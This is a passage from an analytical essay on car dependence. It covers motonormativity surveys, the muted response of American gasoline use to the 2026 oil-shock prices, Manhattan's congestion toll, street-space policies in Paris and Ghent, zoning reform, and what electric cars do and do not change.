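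Walker and colleagues call the tendency to apply softer standards to cars "motonormativity". They found it among non-drivers too. Only 31 percent of people who drove less than once a month agreed with the statement about car fumes, compared with 18 percent of regular drivers. The two groups answered most of the other statements alike.

In *Windshield Bias, Car Brain, Motornormativity*, Goddard (2024) repeated the survey with 403 Americans. Nearly 94 percent objected to exposing others to cigarette smoke, but fewer than 20 percent objected to exposing them to exhaust. Asked about belongings stolen from the street, 36 percent thought the theft was the owner's fault and no business of the police, compared with 2 percent when the stolen item was a car.

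The results are solid, but their meaning is open to argument. Streetsblog USA's *The Dangers of Driving Are Way More Normalized Than We Think* (2023) quotes the New York activist Doug Gordon as saying that "no one drives a cigarette to the grocery store". Someone could consistently object to smoke and tolerate exhaust because driving gets food to the shops and smoking doesn't. Even the question about theft changes more than one thing, since people normally leave locked cars on the street but not bags. Walker replies that the bias was "part of the point", because it comes from society and is more than individual preference.

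*Systemic motonormativity* makes the more basic objection that calling these answers biased requires an unbiased standard, which may not exist. The paper also criticizes the definition for locating the problem in people's minds, when the transport system itself gives drivers priority over everyone else. On this view, a crossing that makes pedestrians wait two minutes is motonormative whatever anyone thinks about it.

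The surveys show that most people judge cars differently from superficially similar things, and that non-drivers largely do the same, but they don't show that these judgments are wrong. Goddard also leaves open whether the attitudes affect how people travel or what policies they support.

In a later survey, *Why do cars get a free ride?*, Walker and te Brömmelstroet (2025) questioned 2,035 people in the Netherlands, Britain and the United States to try to find out where the attitudes come from. This time each person saw both versions of every statement. Dutch respondents showed less bias toward cars than British and American respondents, who showed about the same amount. People who thought their friends and family valued car travel tended to value it more themselves, though they may have been assuming that those close to them agreed.

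The measure of bias was weak. Answers to the five pairs of statements had a consistency score of only 0.28, where researchers usually look for about 0.7. On two of the pairs, the average answer leaned against cars. For instance, people were less willing to have non-drivers' taxes support drivers than to have non-cyclists' taxes support cyclists. Walker and te Brömmelstroet admit that better statements probably exist, but note that dropping any one pair did not change their conclusions.

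Their most useful result may be that 66 percent of the Americans thought they supported travel without a car more than other local people did, while only 8 percent thought they supported it less. If the participants resembled their neighbors, many of them overestimated how unusual their views were. A resident who wants a bus lane but believes nobody else does will probably skip the public hearing. However, the participants had signed up for paid online surveys and were fairly young, so some of them may really have been unusual for their area.

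### The second car, the school and the job

Habits and norms have the most effect through the larger decisions households base on them. For example, a couple might move to a suburb with one car. One of them drives it to work, and the other starts looking for a job.

Suppose a bus averages 10 miles an hour, counting the walk and the wait, and a car averages 30. In half an hour, a commuter can reach jobs up to 5 miles away by bus and up to 15 miles away by car, an area nine times as large. If good jobs were spread evenly, the best one would be within reach of the bus only one time in nine. Jobs cluster near bus routes, which improves the odds, but the best offer will often require a second car, so the couple buys one.

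Buying the car changes the cost of every other trip. Insurance and the loan are due whether or not the couple drive, so a five-mile trip costs only the fuel, about 67 cents at 30 miles to the gallon and $4 a gallon. A bus fare is usually more. Driving now seems the better choice for nearly every trip, which is one reason the couple stop considering the alternatives. They drive short distances too. Walker and colleagues cite official figures showing that 24 percent of car trips in Britain are under two miles, a distance many people could walk or cycle.

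With a car at home in the morning, the couple can also send their child to a school seven miles away that they like better than the local one. The child's friends then live all over the county, so she needs a ride to birthday parties and Saturday games too, and at sixteen she will want a car of her own.

Each step makes sense given the one before, and none looks like a decision to depend on cars. The steps are harder to undo, because the couple can't sell the second car unless one of them finds a job nearer home and the child changes school.

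Their standards may also shift. *Persistence of commuting habits*, a study of people who moved between German regions, starts from the idea that a long commute bothers people less if they have only known long ones. A couple used to driving forty minutes will consider houses that someone from a small town would rule out. When they next move, they will probably look for a place with room for two cars, within driving range of both jobs.

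## What high fuel prices reveal about car dependence

When gasoline prices jump, commutes, school runs and supermarket trips all become more expensive. If people can easily drive less, gasoline use should fall within weeks. If it barely falls, either they have few alternatives or the extra cost is too small to bother them. The 2026 oil shock was large enough to be a useful test.

The war between Iran, the United States and Israel began on February 28, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf. *Is the U.S. Using Less Gasoline and Diesel?* (Davis, 2026) reports that regular gasoline in the United States averaged $4.10 a gallon from March 1 to mid-November, up from $2.94 in the week before the war. In early November, the average was about to drop below $4 for the first time since July (Isidore, 2026).

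That is a rise of 39 percent, but gasoline usually costs more in spring and summer than in February. Compared with the same months of 2025, gasoline prices were 31 percent higher and diesel prices were 51 percent higher. Davis found no discernible fall in the use of either fuel.

### How small a change the data can show

Over a few months, people can skip trips or share rides but can seldom replace the car or move house. Economists therefore estimate a short-run elasticity separately from a long-run one. American short-run estimates run from about −0.04, typical of studies of the early 2000s, to −0.2 or somewhat beyond, typical of studies of the late 1970s. With prices 31 percent higher, the expected change is

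$$\frac{\text{gasoline use in 2026}}{\text{gasoline use in 2025}} = 1.31^{\text{elasticity}}$$

which gives a fall of about 1 percent at −0.04 and about 5 percent at −0.2.

The Federal Highway Administration's *Weekly Gasoline Product Supplied* (2026) provides data to check which is closer. From February 28 to July 31, the country used 57.66 billion gallons, compared with 57.63 billion in the same weeks of 2025. Single weeks ranged from 9 percent below the year before to 7 percent above it. If those swings are random, the 22-week average has a margin of error of about ±1.6 percentage points. A 5 percent fall would stand out, but a 1 percent fall could easily go undetected.

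"Product supplied" is also only a proxy for the gasoline drivers burn. It measures gasoline as it leaves refineries, bulk terminals and the rest of the supply chain, as Geman (2026) explains in *U.S. drivers are just absorbing high gasoline prices*. A rush to fill tanks raises it even if nobody drives farther, and the weekly figures sometimes differ considerably from the final monthly ones. But federal counts of miles driven, which come from a different source, also showed no drop through August.

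A bigger problem is that 2026 differed from 2025 in other ways. Before the war, gasoline use was already 1.1 percent below the previous year, partly because newer cars use less fuel. If that had continued, use would have fallen slightly even at the old price. In Bussewitz (2026), *Global oil demand is dropping, but US drivers keep buying more gas*, Daniel Sternoff of Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy points to people returning to the office from remote work, which would have raised it. If the elasticity was −0.2, changes like that must have raised gasoline use by almost 7 percent in a few months, which is hard to believe. An elasticity of −0.04 remains quite possible.

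Davis was less certain in October. In *Pain at the Pump* (2026), he mentioned growing evidence that American fuel use would be somewhat lower for the year.

### What drivers said they did

In an April Washington Post-ABC News poll, 44 percent of adults said they had cut back on driving. In a June Gallup poll, 57 percent said high prices were causing them to drive less. Davis takes these polls as a reminder of the gap between what people say and what they do.

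Many of the drivers who said they had cut back may have been telling the truth, because the polls asked whether people had cut back, and a small cut counts. In the AAA Foundation's survey, the average American driver covers about 218 miles a week, and the average errand is 7.9 miles. Someone who drops one errand trip a week has therefore cut back by 3.6 percent. If 44 percent of drivers did that and nobody else changed, total driving would fall by 1.6 percent, which is about the smallest change the weekly data can show. If the same people had each cut their driving by 10 percent, the total would have fallen by more than 4 percent, which clearly did not happen.

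Purchase records partly support people's reports that they had cut back. *Same Shock, Different Roads?* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, tracks gas station spending by a panel of 200,000 consumers. Adjusted for prices, their gasoline purchases fell 3 percent from February to March. Gasoline deliveries in roughly the same weeks were 1.3 percent higher than a year earlier. The figures differ partly because they are measured against different periods and because deliveries include gasoline bought by businesses. The rest of the gap may be noise.

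### Who cut back

The panel is most useful for comparing income groups. Dividing the rise in each group's spending by the change in the amount it bought gives the price rise it faced, which can be used to estimate a rough elasticity.

| Household income | Change in spending | Change in gasoline bought | Implied price rise | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $40,000 | +12% | −7% | 20% | −0.4 |
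| Over $125,000 | +19% | −1% | 20% | −0.05 |
| All households | +15% | −3% | 19% | −0.2 |

These elasticities come from one month and are also affected by weather and half-full tanks, so the gap between the groups is more reliable than the exact values. Middle-income households fell in between. The same pattern appeared, with a smaller gap, in the 2022 price shock after Russia invaded Ukraine.

The poorest households in this table are not necessarily the least dependent on cars. A family that earns $200,000 may live next to a train station and keep driving because an extra $10 a week makes no difference to it. Sternoff thinks such households complain about the price without driving less, and notes that gasoline has taken a shrinking share of American household income for years. A family that earns $30,000 may drive less because it has run out of money, and give up visiting relatives or shopping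 at a better supermarket. Liberty Street Economics suggests carpooling and public transit as possible explanations for the cutbacks, but spending records can't show whether people took the bus or skipped the trip.

A flat national total is weaker evidence of car dependence than it looks, because it mixes people who can't drive less with people who don't need to. The low-income figure is better evidence, because these households had the strongest reason to save. When prices rose 20 percent, they still bought 93 percent as much gasoline as before, and so spent more on it.

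Cuts like these may not last, either. In 2022, gasoline purchases returned to their earlier level when prices fell late in the year. If expensive fuel had led many people to discover a bus route they preferred, as the London Underground strike did for some commuters, purchases should have stayed somewhat lower.

### Why the larger response takes years

A household that drives 12,000 miles a year in a car that gets 25 miles to the gallon uses 480 gallons. At $2.94 a gallon, that fuel costs $1,411. To spend no more than that at $4.10 a gallon, the household has to cut its use to 344 gallons.

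It could do so by driving 3,400 fewer miles, which means giving up about eight average errand trips a week. In a suburb where the shops are miles away, that would mean living very differently. Or it could buy a car that gets 35 miles to the gallon and keep making the same trips. The second way is far easier for most people, but it has to wait until they replace their car. Selling an old truck to a neighbor doesn't speed things up much, because the neighbor then drives it. The nation's fuel use falls as efficient new vehicles replace scrapped ones.

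The long-run response of gasoline use to price is the sum of the responses of miles driven and fuel used per mile. Ewing and Cervero cited a long-run elasticity of driving of −0.29. At that elasticity, driving would fall by about 7.5 percent if prices stayed 31 percent higher for many years, and changes in vehicles would reduce gasoline use further.

Gasoline use can fall even as people drive more. According to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Increasing fuel efficiency leads to decreasing gasoline consumption* (2026), Americans used 4 percent less gasoline in 2025 than in 2019. Between 2024 and 2025 they drove 1.2 percent more miles, yet gasoline use fell by about 1 percent because miles per gallon improved by 1.9 percent. Price was not the main reason, since federal standards required carmakers to improve fuel economy. The agency calculates miles per gallon by dividing all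 miles, including those driven in electric cars, by gasoline alone, which makes the fleet look more efficient.

Longer periods of high and low prices fit the same pattern, but they provide weaker evidence. Gasoline use fell steadily from 2008 to 2012, when prices were high, and rose from 2013 to 2019, when they were low. But the first period included the Great Recession and the second an expanding economy, so Davis's chart doesn't show how much of the change was due to price rather than jobs and incomes.

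Carmakers take five to seven years to design a new model and bring it to production, so a price spike that lasts less than a year will change few of the cars on sale. It may have more effect on which cars people choose. In a September survey that Davis cites, 56 percent of drivers said high gasoline prices had made them more interested in electric vehicles, though the polls on driving are a reason to treat this result with some caution.

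High fuel prices may have their most lasting effect on driving among teenagers, if they respond as teenagers did in the late 1970s, but traffic counts won't show it for years.

### Why oil use fell more in other countries

World oil use was 5 million barrels a day lower in the second quarter of 2026 than a year before, a fall of roughly 5 percent, according to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026), which summarizes figures from the International Energy Agency (IEA). American gasoline use rose slightly in the same quarter. Most of this difference has causes other than Americans being less able than people elsewhere to leave their cars at home.

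Much of the fall came from physical shortages of products that have little to do with driving. The IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) for May attributes about half of the cut in its forecast for the year to naphtha, ethane and liquefied petroleum gas, the raw materials of plastics. The Gulf could no longer export them. In India, use of liquefied petroleum gas, mostly a cooking fuel there, dropped by 16 percent in April, and families queued for cylinders. A government cap kept the price Indian drivers paid for gasoline almost the same as in 2022, and they bought more of it than the year before.

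The fall in China's oil imports overstates the fall in its oil use. The June edition of the *Oil Market Report* (2026) puts the drop in crude imports at around 40 percent each for China and Japan, nearly 6 million barrels a day together. China could draw on a large inventory, and it stopped adding to its strategic reserve, which had been taking in nearly a million barrels a day. Its oil use fell by about 1.5 million barrels a day in May, the largest drop in the world. Sternoff estimates that China's demand for gasoline and diesel fell by 500,000 to 600,000 barrels a day, a saving he connects with its growing number of electric vehicles.

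Drivers also stockpiled fuel. British gasoline sales in early March were as much as 39 percent higher than a year earlier, then returned to their earlier growth rate. French sales of road fuel rose almost 25 percent in the first third of March and were 7.1 percent lower in April. Part of the April drop must be due to high prices, and part is due to fuel people already had in their tanks.

Pump prices also rose by very different amounts.

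| Country | Gasoline price by early May | Gasoline use in March, compared with March 2025 | What else affected use |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 40% above the pre-war price | +0.5% | Low fuel taxes passed on most of the rise |
| United Kingdom | 15 to 20% above the pre-war price | +1.9% | Drivers filled up early |
| India | Almost unchanged | +7.8% | Price cap, and rumors that it would end |
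| Japan | Lower than a year earlier | +0.4% | Government subsidies |

March is too early to see the full response, but the table shows why a simple comparison of countries doesn't work. Many governments shielded drivers from the price shock, so those drivers had little reason to drive less. Twenty European governments had cut energy taxes by May. Pakistan, the Philippines and Sri Lanka reduced travel by decree, introducing four-day working weeks that remove a fifth of trips to work whatever fuel costs.

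In Korea and Australia, drivers seem to have responded more directly to price. Pump prices rose in both, and gasoline use in March was 4.3 percent lower in Korea and 5.2 percent lower in Australia. Britain showed no obvious response once the rush to fill up was over, although its cities have far more trains and buses than most American ones. Drivers in rich countries with many cars probably tend to react little in the first weeks, and the United States is unusual mainly because a large price rise has gone so long without a visible fall in use.

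In May, the IEA forecast that American drivers would use about 200,000 fewer barrels of gasoline a day over 2026, a drop of roughly 2 percent. But by the end of July, gasoline use since the start of the war was level with the same period a year earlier.

### Who pays

People who keep driving when fuel prices rise pay more. An average driver whose car gets 24 miles to the gallon uses about 480 gallons a year, so a lasting increase of $1.16 a gallon adds about $557 to that driver's annual fuel bill. A household with two such drivers pays about $1,114 more. Estimates of actual costs are similar in size. One that Geman cites puts the extra gasoline bill at $300 to $730 per household from March to August alone, and *Rising Gas Prices Are Punishing Household Finances* (Freemark, 2026) puts a typical driver's extra fuel cost in September at $65 a month.

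A Brown University tracker that Davis examined gives a larger figure, more than $1,000 per household by October. It multiplies the gallons Americans normally use by the gap between the actual price and the price on the day the war began, adjusted for the season. This method counts every later price change as an effect of the war, including those that followed Ukrainian attacks on Russian refineries. The total includes $73 billion for gasoline and $60 billion for diesel. Households buy little diesel themselves, but trucks, farms and railroads run on it. Most of the cost ends up in the price of food and other goods, so families without cars pay it too.

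The same bill takes up a much larger share of a low income. The next table compares two households that each used 480 gallons before the war, applying the cuts from the New York Fed's panel for a full year.

| | Household earning $30,000 | Household earning $150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in gasoline | 7% | 1% |
| Gallons after the cut | 446 | 475 |
| Extra cost a year | $419 | $537 |
| Share of income | 1.4% | 0.4% |

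The poorer household gives up seven times as much driving and still loses almost four times as large a share of its income. In reality, the richer household would probably use more than 480 gallons, which would narrow the gap somewhat.

Rural households face the same problem over longer distances. Based on Duranton and Turner's mileage figures and a fuel economy of 24 miles per gallon, the $1.16 rise costs each person about $580 a year in the sparsest parts of the country and $377 in the densest. Pickup trucks would widen the difference. *Rural Americans feel the 'sharpest effects' of gas prices on their budgets* (Burt, 2026) reports from Texas that public transport and electric vehicles are often not workable for rural families trying to spend less on fuel.

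### Cars that households can't afford to give up

Transport researchers use the term "forced car ownership" for households that keep a car they can hardly afford because they can't manage without one. One way to find these households is to look for those that own a car but go without other necessities, such as heating or regular meals. An ordinary travel survey doesn't show that they have a problem, since they have a car and use it.

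Most American households with incomes under $25,000 have a vehicle, but that doesn't show how many would keep it if they lived next to a subway station. The 2026 fuel price shock adds some evidence, because it made driving more expensive without giving anyone a new alternative, and low-income households mostly paid the higher price.

Forced ownership also explains why higher fuel prices do little to reduce driving among the households they hurt most. Driving less saves little besides fuel, about $138 a year at the new price for the household in the table above. Getting rid of the car would save far more, but the owner may then have no way to reach work. Higher prices can push such a family to drop the few trips it can spare, but after that it has to find the money elsewhere.

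## What loosens car dependence, and what electric cars leave unchanged

Expensive fuel raises the cost of every trip, including the ones people can't avoid. A road toll can target trips at busy hours into one crowded place where many drivers have another way to travel. On January 5, 2025, New York introduced the first toll of this kind in the United States. Drivers pay $9 a day to take a car into Manhattan south of 60th Street, or $2.25 at night. Two riverside highways are exempt.

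The toll is a much bigger price change than the 2026 oil shock. The rise in gasoline prices added about $1 to a 20-mile round trip in a car that gets 24 miles to the gallon.

### Twenty months of tolls in New York

The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) runs the city's transit and receives the toll revenue. According to its *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026), 11 percent fewer vehicles entered the zone from January to October 2025 than expected without the toll. Miles driven inside the zone fell by 7.1 percent through September.

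The count comes from toll cameras, but the expected number is an estimate. The MTA took its October 2022 and 2023 counts, about 640,000 vehicles a day, and adjusted them for the season, which assumes that traffic would otherwise have stayed level. Entries had fallen by about a quarter since the late 1990s, or roughly 1 percent a year, so one or two points of the 11 percent drop might have happened without the toll.

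The hourly counts are harder to explain without the toll. The peak rate starts at 5 a.m. on weekdays, and 4 to 5 a.m. was the only hour in which more vehicles entered in October 2025 than in October 2023. The largest drops came between 5 and 7 a.m. Trucks and taxis showed no such shift, so it was mostly ordinary drivers who traveled earlier to save money.

Whether traffic moves faster depends on the measure. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026), an analysis of public records, reports that the city's yellow-taxi speed indicator fell to 6.5 miles an hour, the lowest on record, while the state's figures show speeds up 4 percent in 2025. Both figures compare the zone with its own past. Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026), in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, used Google Maps data to compare the zone with a weighted mix of other large American cities, and found speeds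 11 percent higher than they would have been without the toll. If traffic was getting slower everywhere, speeds in the zone could have fallen and still be higher than they would have been without the toll.

The gain shrank from 15 percent in the first four months to 10 percent afterward, probably because some drivers came back once they noticed the roads were faster. Traffic also returns after a highway widening, but a toll keeps charging the drivers who would otherwise fill the road, so part of the gain remains.

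Cook and colleagues found that traffic sped up outside the zone, where opponents had expected drivers to crowd the roads. Speeds rose 6.4 percent on the roads used mostly by people heading to or from the zone, and by 1 to 1.5 percent on highways and main roads that few of them used. But New York's health department found that pollution only held steady or improved slightly around the city (Warren, 2026, *Congestion pricing hasn’t changed much about NYC’s air quality, city report finds*).

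The decline in entries has lasted into the second year. SparkyData found that weekday entries from March to mid-September 2026 were 3.4 percent below the same period of 2025. Entries by cars, pickups and vans fell 7 percent, while entries by taxis and app-based cars, which pay a smaller charge per trip, rose 2 percent. High gasoline prices may have contributed to the decline, though they did not visibly reduce driving nationally.

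A toll raises the price of a trip but leaves homes and jobs where they are. Manhattan's $9 toll works because the subway was already there. The same toll at the entrance to a suburban office park would mostly collect money from people with no other way to get to work. Toll revenue can slowly pay for alternatives, though. The MTA raised over $550 million in the first year, net of costs, and is using the income to support $15 billion of transit projects.

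Institutions nearly stopped the toll several times. Congress blocked one plan in 1977, the state Assembly let another die in 2008, and the governor paused the current one for months in 2024 before reviving it at $9 instead of $15. The Trump administration tried to cancel it in 2025. A federal judge ruled for the MTA in March 2026, and the government has appealed, arguing that a federal agency can reverse an approval (Colon, 2026, *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King*). The transit projects now give the MTA and its contractors a strong reason to defend the toll, much as Germany's renewable power law created its own defenders.

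### Taking street space from cars

Paris has relied more on taking space from cars. The city government has turned traffic lanes into bus and bicycle lanes and closed the expressway along the Seine. In 2025 it removed about 6,400 parking spaces, 5 percent of the total, according to Ville de Paris' *Les chiffres clés 2025 des déplacements parisiens* (2026). Traffic on the city's main streets was 60 percent lower in 2025 than in 2002.

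The average speed of the remaining cars on those streets fell from 16.6 kilometers an hour to 9.6, according to Ville de Paris' *La circulation* (2026). New York kept its streets largely as they were and charged people to drive on them, so the remaining drivers saved time. Paris gave some of its road space to people who weren't driving, so driving now takes longer, which discourages it as a toll would but raises no money.

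The 60 percent figure covers 210 kilometers of streets with sensors, so it would miss cars that moved to side streets. Traffic on the ring road also fell, by about 20 percent, so the cars did not simply move there. Without a comparison city, it is unclear how much of the decline would have happened anyway, but a decline of nearly 4 percent a year for 23 years is hard to attribute to chance.

Paris was also an easy place to do this. Its residents make 0.3 car trips a day on average, compared with 0.9 in the inner suburbs and 2.1 in the outer ones, according to a 2023 survey published by Ville de Paris (2024). Cars account for only 4 percent of trips within the city. Most of the remaining driving in the region is in places where the city has no authority over the streets.

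Ghent, in Belgium, changed its traffic in one weekend with almost no new construction. Before 2017, nearly 40 percent of the motor traffic in its center was only passing through. According to the European Commission, the city divided the center into six zones that drivers could travel between only by the ring road. Workers changed about 80 streets and 2,500 signs that weekend. People could still drive to any address in the center, but a short drive across it became a long one, while the bicycle route stayed direct.

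Between 2016 and 2018, motor traffic in and out of the center fell 17 percent and cycling rose 60 percent, according to Stad Gent's *mobility in Ghent* (2023), a presentation by the city government. But residents had been switching from cars for years. These are the shares of trips given in Stad Gent's *mobiliteit in Gent* (2019):

| Year | Car, as driver or passenger | Bicycle | Walking | Bus or tram |
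|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 59% | 14% | 17% | 5% |
| 2012 | 54% | 22% | 14% | 5% |
| 2015 | 45% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| 2018 | 39% | 33% | 13% | 10% |

The car's share fell by nine points in the three years before 2015 and by six in the three years that include the new plan. The plan may have kept the decline going after the easiest switches away from driving had been made, but the survey can't show that the plan sped it up. A larger fall in car use, from 55 percent to 27, is the city's target for 2030, according to the EU Urban Mobility Observatory.

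Residents got used to the plan fairly quickly. TML's *Assessment of Gent's traffic circulation plan*, an evaluation done for the city, found that most people approved and that the gap between supporters and opponents had narrowed since the first evaluation a year earlier. People did not have to give up their cars, either. Stad Gent's *Mobiliteitsonderzoek 2024* (2025), a survey of 823 residents, found that two thirds of households still had at least one parking place for a car near home.

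### Several policies at once

Improving the alternatives without making driving harder takes few cars off the road. Metz cites a study of new cycle routes in eight British cities in which only 5 percent of cyclists said they would otherwise have gone by car. British planning guidance assumes a larger effect, with 24 fewer people in cars for every 100 new cyclists. When the German state of Hesse gave a group of its employees free public transport, their car use did not decline. This result is less hopeful than that of the small Japanese experiment with free bus passes, but it is probably better evidence of what happens at scale.

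Buehler and colleagues (2017) studied the largest cities in Austria, Switzerland and Germany. They concluded that coordinated packages had worked, with better transit and denser building alongside measures that made driving slower, less convenient and more expensive. Metz gives the changes in the car's share of trips over about 25 years:

| City | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
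| Vienna | 40% | 27% | −13 |
| Zurich | 39% | 30% | −9 |
| Munich | 40% | 33% | −7 |
| Hamburg | 48% | 42% | −6 |
| Berlin | 35% | 30% | −5 |

Car share fell by an average of 8 points, or about a third of a point a year. These cities all had good transit to begin with, and the study chose them because their car share had fallen, so the table doesn't show how often such packages succeed. It also doesn't show which policies caused the decline. Still, the finding fits the argument that lock-in has several causes, each sufficient on its own. Drivers with free parking at the office have little reason to switch to a new tram, and making parking expensive does little where there is no tram to switch to.

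Metz stresses how much driving is left, but attachment to cars may be a smaller obstacle than that suggests, at least in big cities. *Overcoming urban car dependence* (Rode, 2023) describes research that sorted people in London and Berlin by their attitudes to travel. Only 13 percent in one city and 16 percent in the other were so attached to driving that policy would struggle to change it.

### Changing the rules

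Tolls and traffic plans work where people already live close to the places they need to go. In a car suburb, the rules on lot size, parking and single-use zoning have to change first. Several places loosened these rules long enough ago that results are now available.

Buffalo, New York, ended parking minimums across the city in 2017. Among 36 major projects in the next few years, those that mixed homes with shops or offices provided 53 percent fewer spaces than the old rules would have required. Single-use projects together provided more than the old minimum. The parking minimums had been limiting walkable, mixed-use building, while developers of single-use projects kept building for drivers because their customers wanted it.

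Minneapolis ended single-family-only zoning and parking minimums and allowed larger buildings along transit routes. The Pew Charitable Trusts found that from 2017 to 2022 the city's housing stock grew 12 percent, compared with 4 percent in the rest of Minnesota, and its rents rose 1 percent, compared with 14 percent. Most of the new homes were in large apartment buildings, and few were in the duplexes and triplexes that caused most of the argument. Auckland, New Zealand, allowed denser housing on about three quarters of its residential land in 2016, and economists there estimate that this added nearly 22,000 building permits in five years, about 4 percent of the housing stock.

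These results concern housing and parking, not driving. If Minneapolis's population density had risen by the full 12 percent, Duranton and Turner's elasticity of −0.07 would imply about 0.8 percent less driving per person. The reduction could be larger where new homes are next to shops and transit, but a few years of building can't change a city's travel by much.

American states have begun to overrule local zoning, which shifts the decision away from the neighbors with the most reason to object. California's SB 79, signed in October 2025 and in force from July 2026, allows apartment buildings near major transit stops in the state's largest urban counties regardless of local zoning. Of two 2025 Texas laws for large cities, one allows apartments on land zoned for shops and offices, and the other stops cities from requiring lots larger than 3,000 square feet in new subdivisions. A circle with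 a half-mile radius could hold about 5,500 houses on lots of that size, compared with about 1,100 at the average minimum lot size far from the old Los Angeles streetcar lines.

Washington State's 2025 parking law bars cities from requiring more than two parking spaces per 1,000 square feet of shop. On the 10,000-square-foot site used earlier, a one-story shop could then cover about 6,060 square feet instead of 4,350. Laws like this only permit denser building, so an owner still has to find it profitable, and they are too new to have changed cities much.

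### How fast a place can change

Suppose owners replace 1 percent of buildings each year, choosing among old and new alike. The share that is new after $t$ years is

$$1 - 0.99^{t}$$

which gives 26 percent after 30 years. Cars turn over much faster. The table assumes that 6 percent of them are replaced each year, which is close to the ratio of new-car sales to cars on the road in the United States.

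| Years | New buildings, at 1 percent a year | New cars, at 6 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 46% |
| 30 | 26% | 84% |
| 50 | 39% | 95% |

Half the buildings would still be old after 68 years. A growing city changes faster because it also builds on empty land, and a shrinking city changes more slowly. A city can also concentrate new buildings around its stations, where they help most, but even the new buildings mostly stand on old streets.

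If people in the replacement buildings drove 20 percent less than before, a generous assumption given the evidence on density, total driving would be about 5 percent lower after 30 years. A reform that seems to have failed after five years may therefore be working as fast as the replacement of buildings allows.

### When the offices closed

In the spring of 2020, the pandemic interrupted nearly everyone's commute at once, and for far longer than the Tube strike had. If driving were mainly a habit, this should have been an unusually good chance to break it.

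The Census Bureau found that 5.7 percent of American workers usually worked from home in 2019, 17.9 percent in 2021 and more than 13 percent in 2024. Total driving fell by about 11 percent in 2020, but by 2024 Americans were driving more miles than before the pandemic.

This is partly because working from home saves few miles relative to total driving. About 12 million more Americans usually worked from home in 2024 than in 2019. If three quarters of them would otherwise have driven 32 miles a day for 230 days a year, they saved about 66 billion miles. That is only 2 percent of national driving, so a few years of population growth and some extra errands could easily hide it. Commutes are also a minority of trips, and people who save an hour may use it to go somewhere else. In Flanders, according to the Flemish government (Vlaamse overheid), people worked from home more often than before the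 pandemic, but this barely affected the number of trips they made, although car trips remained below the earlier level.

Some people who worked from home moved farther out. Economists studying American postal and housing data found that households and businesses shifted from the dense centers of large cities toward their suburbs, a shift they called the "donut effect". Someone who goes to the office two days a week instead of five can have a commute two and a half times as long without increasing their weekly commuting mileage, but they then drive to the supermarket from a less walkable place.

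The pandemic disrupted transit habits more than driving habits. Metz notes that by the summer of 2020, car use in London was above 90 percent of its pre-pandemic level, while public transport use was at about half. By the autumn of 2022, car use was at around 95 percent and public transport use at around 85 percent. Fear of infection explains the gap in 2020 but hardly explains the one that remained in 2022.

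Remote work probably lasted because employers, software and expectations about meetings changed along with the individual worker. Shopping streets, schools and bus routes did not change in a comparable way, so people went back to driving to shops and schools. This favors the sociologists' account of shared practices over the idea that a long enough interruption breaks a habit.

### What an electric car replaces

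Electric cars eliminate gasoline without anyone having to move, rezone or take the bus. They also make driving cheaper. A household that drives 12,000 miles a year at 25 miles per gallon pays about $1,970 for gasoline at $4.10 a gallon. Charging an electric car that goes 3.5 miles per kilowatt-hour would cost about $580 for the same distance, at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Replacing a gasoline car with an electric one leaves the supermarket as far away as before. The car needs the same lane and parking space, and the household still has to buy, insure and repair it. Rode estimates that a driver going 50 kilometers an hour takes up 160 square meters of road, and notes that cars are parked 97 percent of the time. Neither figure depends on the motor. He also accuses carmakers of using electrification to sell ever heavier vehicles. Teenagers, and adults who can't drive, gain only cleaner and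 quieter streets.

Cheaper miles are likely to increase driving somewhat, which would add to traffic. The long-run elasticity of −0.29 would imply over 40 percent more miles when fuel cost per mile falls by 70 percent, but an increase that large is implausible, because a 70 percent drop is far outside the range the studies covered and people have only so much time to spend in the car.

Norway has gone furthest in switching to electric cars. After three decades of tax advantages, more than nine in ten new cars sold there in 2025 were fully electric. Its cities still treat cars as a problem. Electric cars once passed through their toll rings free, but Oslo and Bergen now charge them. National policy is for transit, cycling and walking to absorb all growth in travel in the largest urban areas.

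In China, electric and plug-in hybrid cars made up more than 60 percent of new car sales in August 2026, and they helped the country use less gasoline during the oil shock. But Beijing rations license plates for electric cars as well as gasoline ones, because its roads are congested.

### Do high fuel prices speed the switch?

Energy Institute Blog's *Fuel Price Spikes and the Clean Transportation Revolution* (2026), by Andrew Campbell of the University of California, Berkeley, argues that a temporary rise in gasoline prices is unlikely to push Americans into electric cars, though some clean-energy advocates expected $4 gasoline to do so. The battery-electric share of new American cars fell from 10 percent in August 2025 to 6 percent in August 2026, despite the war.

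That comparison is unfair to the advocates, because a federal tax credit expired in between. Buyers rushed to claim it in August 2025, and the price of an electric car then rose by as much as $7,500. The share might have fallen further without expensive gasoline, and Campbell cites research showing that gasoline prices influence who buys an electric car. He lists other obstacles, including high electricity prices, high interest rates and household budgets strained by fuel costs.

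European sales rose 36 percent over the same year, and fuel prices were high there too. Campbell thinks the cheaper Chinese models that Europe lets in may be a major reason for the rise. If so, the purchase price matters more than the pump price, and a fuel shock speeds the switch mainly where people can afford an electric car. Driving itself spread in much the same way, as cars became affordable.

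More electric cars would have softened the shock. Econbrowser's *Gasoline Implications of a Higher EV Fleet Share* (2026) uses a regression that economist Menzie Chinn calls quick and dirty. Each extra percentage point of electric and hybrid cars in the fleet is associated with 1.17 percent lower gasoline use, which implies that a share like Germany's would cut American use by about 4.4 percent. That estimate is probably too high, because switching 1 percent of cars can't save much more than 1 percent of the gasoline unless their owners drive more than average, and hybrids still burn some.

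### Replacing the input or reducing the need

Replacing a system's input keeps the same system but runs it on something else, as an electric car does with electricity. Reducing the need for the system lets people get what they want while using it less, as when a shop opens within walking distance. In the emissions identity, replacing the input affects the cars and their fuel, while reducing the need affects miles per person.

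They perform differently over 30 years in the suburb of 10,000 people. The table uses the turnover rates above and assumes that every new car is electric and that people in replaced homes drive 20 percent less. It leaves out power plant emissions.

| After 30 years | Tonnes of CO2 from exhaust a year | Miles driven a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 30,000 | 80.0 million |
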